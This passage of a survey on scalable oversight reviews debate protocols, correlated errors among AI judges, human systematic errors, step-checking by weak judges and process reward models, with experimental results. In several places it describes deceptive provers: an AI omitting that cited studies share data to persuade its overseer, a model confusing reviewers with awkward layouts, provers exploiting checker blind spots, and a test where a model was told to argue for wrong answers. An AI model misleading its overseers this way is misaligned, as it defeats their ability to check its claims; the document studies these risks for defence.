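A person judges the remaining claim at the lowest level. The critic needs to understand only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them is false, so an obfuscated argument gives the prover no advantage. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, while prover-estimator debate is guaranteed to give good results only on average over many questions.

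If the prover's answer is false, one run catches it with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. Repeating the run enough times brings the probability of catching it as close to certainty as the overseer wants. The table shows how many runs it takes to catch a false answer with 99% probability when every claim rests on 99 subclaims. Each run ends with at most one human judgement.

| Every claim rests on | Sensitivity | Runs, one level | Runs, three levels |
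|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 subclaims, where a majority is enough | 3.9 | 16 | 268 |
| 50 of 99 subclaims, where a majority is enough | 50 | 228 | about 576,000 |
| 99 of 99 subclaims, where all are necessary | 99 | 454 | about 4.5 million |

The three-level argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom, so making 268 judgements is far less work than checking them all. In the other two rows, checking every relevant claim would take less work than sampling. Deeper arguments also need more runs, and even with a sensitivity of 3.9 at each level, ten levels would take over three million.

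Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. To be right 99% of the time, the critic and the judge together need at least $0.98\,\rho^d$ answers from the oracle, which is 58 for the first row. This holds even if the critic is honest and can see the whole argument. (The halving debate consults a person only once because its critic works out all the other answers itself.)

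A fragile argument therefore needs either a trusted party that knows the result of every step, such as an honest critic, or a verifier that can see inside the black box. Li and colleagues think the second option is implausible when the black box is human judgement.

### Can redundancy repair a fragile argument?

Researchers disagree about how much useful reasoning is stable. Li and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, regard any fragile argument from fuzzy human judgements as suspect. Barnes and Christiano accept that robust arguments are safer but believe many important decisions can't be justified by a short argument or a robust one. Their honest physics arguments contained dozens of claims, and a mistake in any one of many of these claims could have ruined the conclusion.

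In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI, which helped to develop prover-estimator debate, expects most practical computations to have at least one unstable point. This is usually the step where the model interprets the question. If a model misunderstands the question before it weighs 99 papers, weighing them correctly won't help. The theorems assume that everyone, including the estimator, knows where the unstable points are, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

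One hope is that the prover could give Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument, where one wrong step ruins the result, and use prover-estimator debate for the parts that rest on evidence. This helps with long calculations but not with interpreting a question, where one mistake can also ruin the result but there is no exact statement to prove.

Error correction might also help. In the 1950s John von Neumann showed that a machine built from unreliable parts can work reliably if it duplicates them and takes majority votes, provided the parts fail independently. UK AISI asks whether a similar theorem holds for arguments in natural language. Suppose a contract's meaning depends on which country's law applies, and a lawyer gets this right 95% of the time. If three lawyers answer independently, the majority is right 99.3% of the time. But if the contract contains a misleading phrase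 that fools all of them, three lawyers are no better than one.

### How independent are the judges?

Measurements on AI judges are discouraging. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $c$, their votes contain about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,c}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families what short texts imply and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. On one dataset they agreed unanimously about 319 items, and independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of those. The models were right on 90.9%. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

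Kohli's panel included old models such as GPT-4o, but newer ones don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly more often than one model alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accurate models share more of their errors.

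Weaker models can add independence. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones, the number of effective judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below that of the three frontier models. (The formula measures how much the average error varies, so it doesn't directly predict how often a majority is right.)

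The stability condition allows for correlated errors, since it limits only each subclaim's own chance of being wrong. But correlated errors make it harder to establish that this chance is small. If nine studies are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 99.9% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time when they all rely on the same dataset and are right or wrong together. An AI system trying to persuade its overseer can cite all nine and leave out where the data came from.

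*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training an AI system under human review may unintentionally make its mistakes harder to find. The training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. The paper also concludes that debate and similar methods lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

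### When people share a mistake

In Kohli's tests, people's errors were less correlated than the models'. But the correct answer was defined as whatever most of the 100 people said, so an error that most people make would have counted as correct.

Repeating a question doesn't remove such an error. If 70% of people misjudge a certain kind of clause, the majority of nine people is wrong 90% of the time, and the majority of 101 is almost always wrong. Every protocol that uses an oracle would then verify the wrong result. Some evidence suggests that scalable oversight experiments have understated this problem. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple protocols working, and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

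UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, without anyone knowing which. The critic may then overrule human answers, but only on that fraction:

1. The verifier saves a copy of the critic before the debate starts.
2. Whenever a question would go to a person, the verifier restores the copy and asks it whether to reject the person's answer.
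3. If the copy rejects it, the critic may replace the answer with any other.
4. The verifier also tries the copy on a random sample of questions, to make sure that it doesn't reject more than the permitted fraction.

When the debaters have unlimited power, the prover can win only if its argument is also robust to human error, meaning that it survives any set of mistakes of that size by the people who check the answers.

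The difficulty is choosing which questions to sample. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. A commenter also objected that $\varepsilon$ is hard to measure when nobody has correct answers to compare with, and that a tiny fraction of all questions may include every question that matters to a particular dispute. One reply was to have teams of experts spend much more time on a sample. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops being useful and then reduce it a little, but that shows how much error the system can tolerate, not how much people make.

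### What to measure

The disagreement about real reasoning could be settled by experiment, using hard questions whose answers are already known, for example from decided court cases, engineering failures or scientific findings that others have replicated. Models would write the most stable arguments they can for the true answers, and the most convincing ones they can for false answers. Three figures would then matter:

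- The sensitivity and depth of the true arguments. Once an argument's structure is explicit, a computer can calculate its sensitivity, so nobody has to guess it from a few random changes. The interpretation of the question has to count as a step, or the figure will look too good.
- How often an equally capable model can find the flaw in a false argument. If it usually can, halving and similar debates may work even for fragile deductions. If it does no better than chance, obfuscation is a practical problem and not only a theoretical one.
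- How often several people make the same mistake about the subclaims that trained debaters actually bring to them. Ordinary questions won't do, and the correct answers have to come from somewhere other than a majority of the same people.

The experiment would also have to cover arguments of different lengths. A sensitivity of 3.9 is manageable at three levels but not at ten, so success on short questions would be weak evidence of success on the long ones for which people need scalable oversight.

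## Can a weak judge check a single step?

The protocols for human judgement all end with someone judging whether one small item, such as a complaint or a clause, is right. The theorems assume that this last check takes little work, and most also assume that its result is correct. But when the step is a sentence in ordinary language, the checker is a person or a weaker AI model, and either can make a mistake.

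*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites 2020 work in which Saunders and colleagues split arguments into steps and showed each judge only one step. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Allowing for the checker's mistakes

The same paper, from September 2026, works out what a review can guarantee when the person doing it sometimes slips. In its main example, an AI model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists everything that has to hold, for instance that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. The organizer then picks requirements from the list at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Three numbers describe each check:

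- $q$ is the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. With 100 requirements it is 99/100, because a random pick finds a single conflict one time in 100, whatever the model answers.
- $c$ is the lowest probability with which the person carries out the check correctly.
- $a$ is the lowest probability with which an honest model gives a usable answer.

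A false claim fails whenever the check would expose it and the person makes no mistake. It therefore passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c\,(1-q).$$

The organizer keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by $1/\bar q$, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The organizer accepts the claim once the score reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 if false claims should get through at most 5% of the time.

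If the claim is false, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a game that doesn't favor the gambler. It grows by a factor of $1/\bar q$ with probability at most $\bar q$ and otherwise drops to zero, so its expected value never grows. A gambler who starts such a game with one dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. By the same reasoning, the organizer accepts a false claim with probability at most $\delta$ whatever the model does, which is the soundness theorem. This holds even if the rounds aren't independent and the model adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

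Adding checks to catch false claims also gives true claims more chances to fail. The theorem guarantees only that a true claim survives $n$ checks with probability at least $(ac)^n$. The table shows the worst case for a model that always gives usable answers and a person who carries out 98% of checks correctly, with a target of 5% for false acceptances.

| A correct check exposes a false claim | Checks needed | True claims that survive |
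|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 5 | 90% |
| 1 time in 7 | 20 | 67% |
| 1 time in 100 | 305 | 0.2% |

In the second row, a true claim passes each check with probability 0.98. It passes all 20 with probability $0.98^{20}$, or about 0.67, so the organizer may reject a third of all true claims. In the last row, going through the 100 requirements once is better than checking at random, because it takes a third of the work and misses a conflict at most 2% of the time. But a correct schedule might still pass only 13% of the time.

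The published protocol rejects a claim at the first failed check, and a more lenient rule would help. If the organizer in the second row made 32 checks and allowed one failure, false claims would still be accepted at most 5% of the time, and true claims at least 87% of the time.

Dividing a hard check into easy ones can also help, since people make fewer mistakes on easy ones. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two matrices (tables of numbers). A person who redoes the multiplication and gets it right only 93.8% of the time may accept a false claim 6.2% of the time, above the 5% target. Freivalds' test takes much less arithmetic. The person multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by the same random list of zeros and ones and compares the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In the paper's example, five of these tests reduce the bound on false acceptances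 to 3.3%, and a true claim passes at least 91.1% of the time. However, the reliability figures come from an assumed formula for mental load. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, redoing it would also meet the targets for both false and true claims.

Nobody has measured such figures for people reviewing an AI model's claims. Measuring them would be hard, because $c$ has to hold for every answer the model might give. A dishonest model could make reviewers more likely to slip by sending accurate records in a confusing layout, and an average over ordinary reviews would not reveal this effect.

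### Whether the judge looks

Several experiments from 2026 used weaker AI models as judges. In the first, the main question was whether the judge does the check at all. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models answer 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A weaker model then judged whether each answer was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the strong model defends its answer and nobody objects. In debate, a second copy of the strong model reads the answer, decides for itself whether it agrees, and argues for its view.

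The judges' scores are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
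| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. They show how often the judge did some checking of its own instead of summarizing what the debaters had said. In the two pairings where debate made almost no difference, the judges checked less once a critic had spoken.

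*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a programming problem about building a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. The proposed program rejected requests only when $s$ was smaller than $n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n - 1$. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic named the correct bound, the judge rederived it, tried $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, saw that the sum has to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

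In the second case, a program gave a wrong result for $n = 0$, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks in which the program treated $n = 0$ as a special case, although the program contained no such case. The judge then dismissed the critic's objection with high confidence. It made this mistake even though halving or cross-examination could not have made the disputed step any smaller.

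Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected hardly changed. This is useful in training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone didn't predict where debate would help. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. The gain also depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

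The critic's first message accounted for nearly all of the gain. Without the rebuttals, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a single independent objection helps, but it provides little evidence about the debates in the theorems, where every round narrows the dispute. It also had no debater assigned to deceive the judge.

### Short steps that require knowledge

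A judge can check a program by trying an input, but many steps in an argument are statements of fact. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests a dialogue called prover-verifier deliberation on two sets of multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The other set is 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder and covers many academic fields.

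The prover picks an answer and supports it with three to five short subclaims. The verifier can then accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest subclaim. The exchange lasts at most 12 turns. The table compares two groups of answers, those that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed, and all the rest.

| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
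|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On the harder questions, Haiku's acceptance was no longer evidence that an answer was right. It accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones, though this difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a much better verifier on the same questions, but it still accepted 37% of GPT-5.5's wrong first answers.

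Breaking an argument into smaller steps reduces how much the judge has to read at once, but not how much it has to know. A judge that knows no chemistry can still notice that a sign has changed between two lines of a derivation. But if a step states a fact about a rare compound, a judge that doesn't know the fact can't check it, however short the step is.

Even on GPQA, repeated sampling was a strong alternative to the dialogue. Sedoc and colleagues also asked Sonnet 4.6 each question eight times and trusted the answer only when all eight attempts agreed. This method covered 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of the answers it trusted were right. The dialogue covered 77% with 84.2% accuracy, but used about three model calls per question instead of eight. The two methods made partly different mistakes, since the dialogue flagged eight of the 12 questions on which all eight attempts agreed on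 a wrong answer.

### When the experts settle it themselves

If a judge can't follow a dispute between experts, the experts could try to resolve it first. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues compared this approach with debate. They chose 620 difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then chose the final answer.

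| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Both experts argue separately | 57.0% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Exactly one of the two experts was right, so a judge guessing at random would have scored 50%. Debate did no better, but disagreement resolution beat it in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set.

But the judge contributed almost nothing to this success. The experts nearly always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini then adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always believing the stronger expert of each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution. The method lets two honest experts pool what they know, and Jiang and colleagues state that they assume honesty. If both experts wanted the judge to accept the same false answer, it would. With stronger judges, debate scored about three points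 higher, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate depends on a judge that can check the claims it is given.

### Training a program to check steps

Developers can also train a model, called a process reward model, to check each step of a chain of thought. They use these models to choose between solutions and to train other models. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, March 2026) works out what this kind of training can guarantee.

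In this model, a checker reads a problem and a chain of thought and names the first wrong step, or says that there is none. An expert then reveals the right answer, and the checker learns from it before the next problem arrives. The checker makes a soundness mistake if it accepts a bad step, either by naming a step too late or by missing the error entirely. It makes a completeness mistake if it names a step too early, which rejects a good one.

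Suppose there are 1,024 candidate rules for what counts as a valid step, and one of them always matches the expert's judgment. The checker could follow the majority of the rules that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so the checker makes at most 10 mistakes. If the checker must never accept a bad step, it has to reject any step that fails even one of the remaining rules. Wrongly rejecting a valid step may eliminate only one rule, so the checker can make as many as 1,023 of these mistakes.

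Between these extremes, allowing even one or two soundness mistakes makes a big difference. The bound from Balcan and colleagues is 44 mistakes of both kinds together if one soundness mistake is allowed, and 18 if two are. They also define a complexity measure that gives the exact optimum for any set of rules and any number of allowed soundness mistakes.

A good checker can turn an unreliable solver into a reliable one. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step argument without error about once in a million attempts. If a perfect checker lets it retry each step up to 15 times, it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. With a learned checker, the combined system outputs either a chain of thought or "I don't know". The checker's soundness mistakes determine how often the system outputs a wrong chain of thought, while its completeness mistakes mostly add to the "I don't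 know" answers.

The checker must be allowed to make its own mistakes during training. If it is trained only on transcripts from a perfect checker, the data never include what the solver writes after a wrongful rejection. After such a rejection, the solver may try a kind of bad step that never appeared in training. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for some sets of rules, training only on these transcripts can multiply the rate of soundness errors by a factor that grows with the complexity of the set.

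### Average accuracy and determined provers

The bounds of 10 or 1,023 mistakes hold for any sequence of arguments, even one an adversary chooses, but only while an expert keeps correcting the checker. Once training ends and the expert leaves, the guarantee holds only on average, over new problems from the same source with steps from the same solver. It doesn't cover a different solver, or the same solver after somebody has trained it to get past the checker.

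A prover can seek out the steps that a checker misjudges, just as trained debaters might seek out the questions that people get wrong. Even if the checker misjudges only one step in a thousand during training, a prover that discovers what those steps have in common can use steps like them in every argument. An interactive proof doesn't have this weakness, because its error bound holds for every prover.

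*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports a small test with deceptive provers. Sonnet 4.6 was given the correct answers to the 198 GPQA questions and told to argue for wrong ones. Haiku 4.5, which didn't know Sonnet was doing this, accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. It accepted 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be due to chance. These low rates are for one model under two sets of instructions, and Sonnet couldn't practise against Haiku to learn which arguments worked.

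### What a model learns from a judge who errs

The expert who trains a checker, or judges debates during training, can also be wrong. Lechner and colleagues proved in November 2026 that in debate, such errors can multiply the learner's mistakes. In ordinary learning, where the learner is given the answer after every attempt, $k$ wrong answers from the expert add only about $k$ mistakes plus a smaller term.

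One example from the paper shows why debaters, who see only verdicts, fare worse. Every question in a long series has the same answer, yes or no, and the debaters have to find out which. Each question allows four debates. Under the judge's rules, three lead to the right answer, and the fourth, which is badly argued, leads to the wrong one. If the judge always follows the rules, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the series is.

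Now suppose that in a random third of the rounds the judge gives the wrong answer whatever the debaters say, and in the rest it is right with probability $3/4$. If the debaters can't tell which rounds are which, each verdict is right with probability $2/3 \cdot 3/4 = 1/2$, so they learn nothing from it and are wrong half the time.

The damage is also limited. If the best debaters would make $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, then with a judge who errs $k$ times, cooperating debaters have a strategy that makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average. For $d = 10$ and $k = 100$, that bound is 16,000 mistakes. This is again a worst case, but a low error rate for the judge doesn't by itself guarantee a low error rate for the model.

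### An experiment with people

The experiments with AI judges can't show how well people check steps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a study with three groups of reviewers. The first group reviews each claim in one pass. The second checks small steps with all the evidence laid out in advance. The third checks small steps and asks the model for evidence when needed. All three work on comparable claims and have the same total time. Comparing the first two groups would show whether small steps help, and comparing the last two would show whether asking the model for evidence helps.

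Such a study needs arguments whose errors experts have already located, so that reviewers get credit for finding the actual error and not for guessing the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues released such a collection, FindTheFlaws, in 2025. Its five sets of questions cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, and come with long solutions that experts have either confirmed or marked with specific errors.

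To answer the question for oversight, the study would also need a prover that has practised misleading reviewers. Developers could train a model to get false claims past one group of reviewers, test it on a new group, and repeat until it stops improving. They would have to record each check separately, including whether the reviewer looked at the evidence, because the final verdict alone doesn't show why a review failed. This would take a lot of reviewing. Showing with 95% confidence that people carry out even one kind of check correctly at least 98% of the time would take 149 checks without a mistake.

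If reviewers stayed that reliable against a practised prover, developers could calculate how many checks a claim needs, as in the schedule example. If their reliability kept falling as the prover practised, more checks by the same people would not restore the guarantee, and the protocol would have to end with a step that a program can check exactly.
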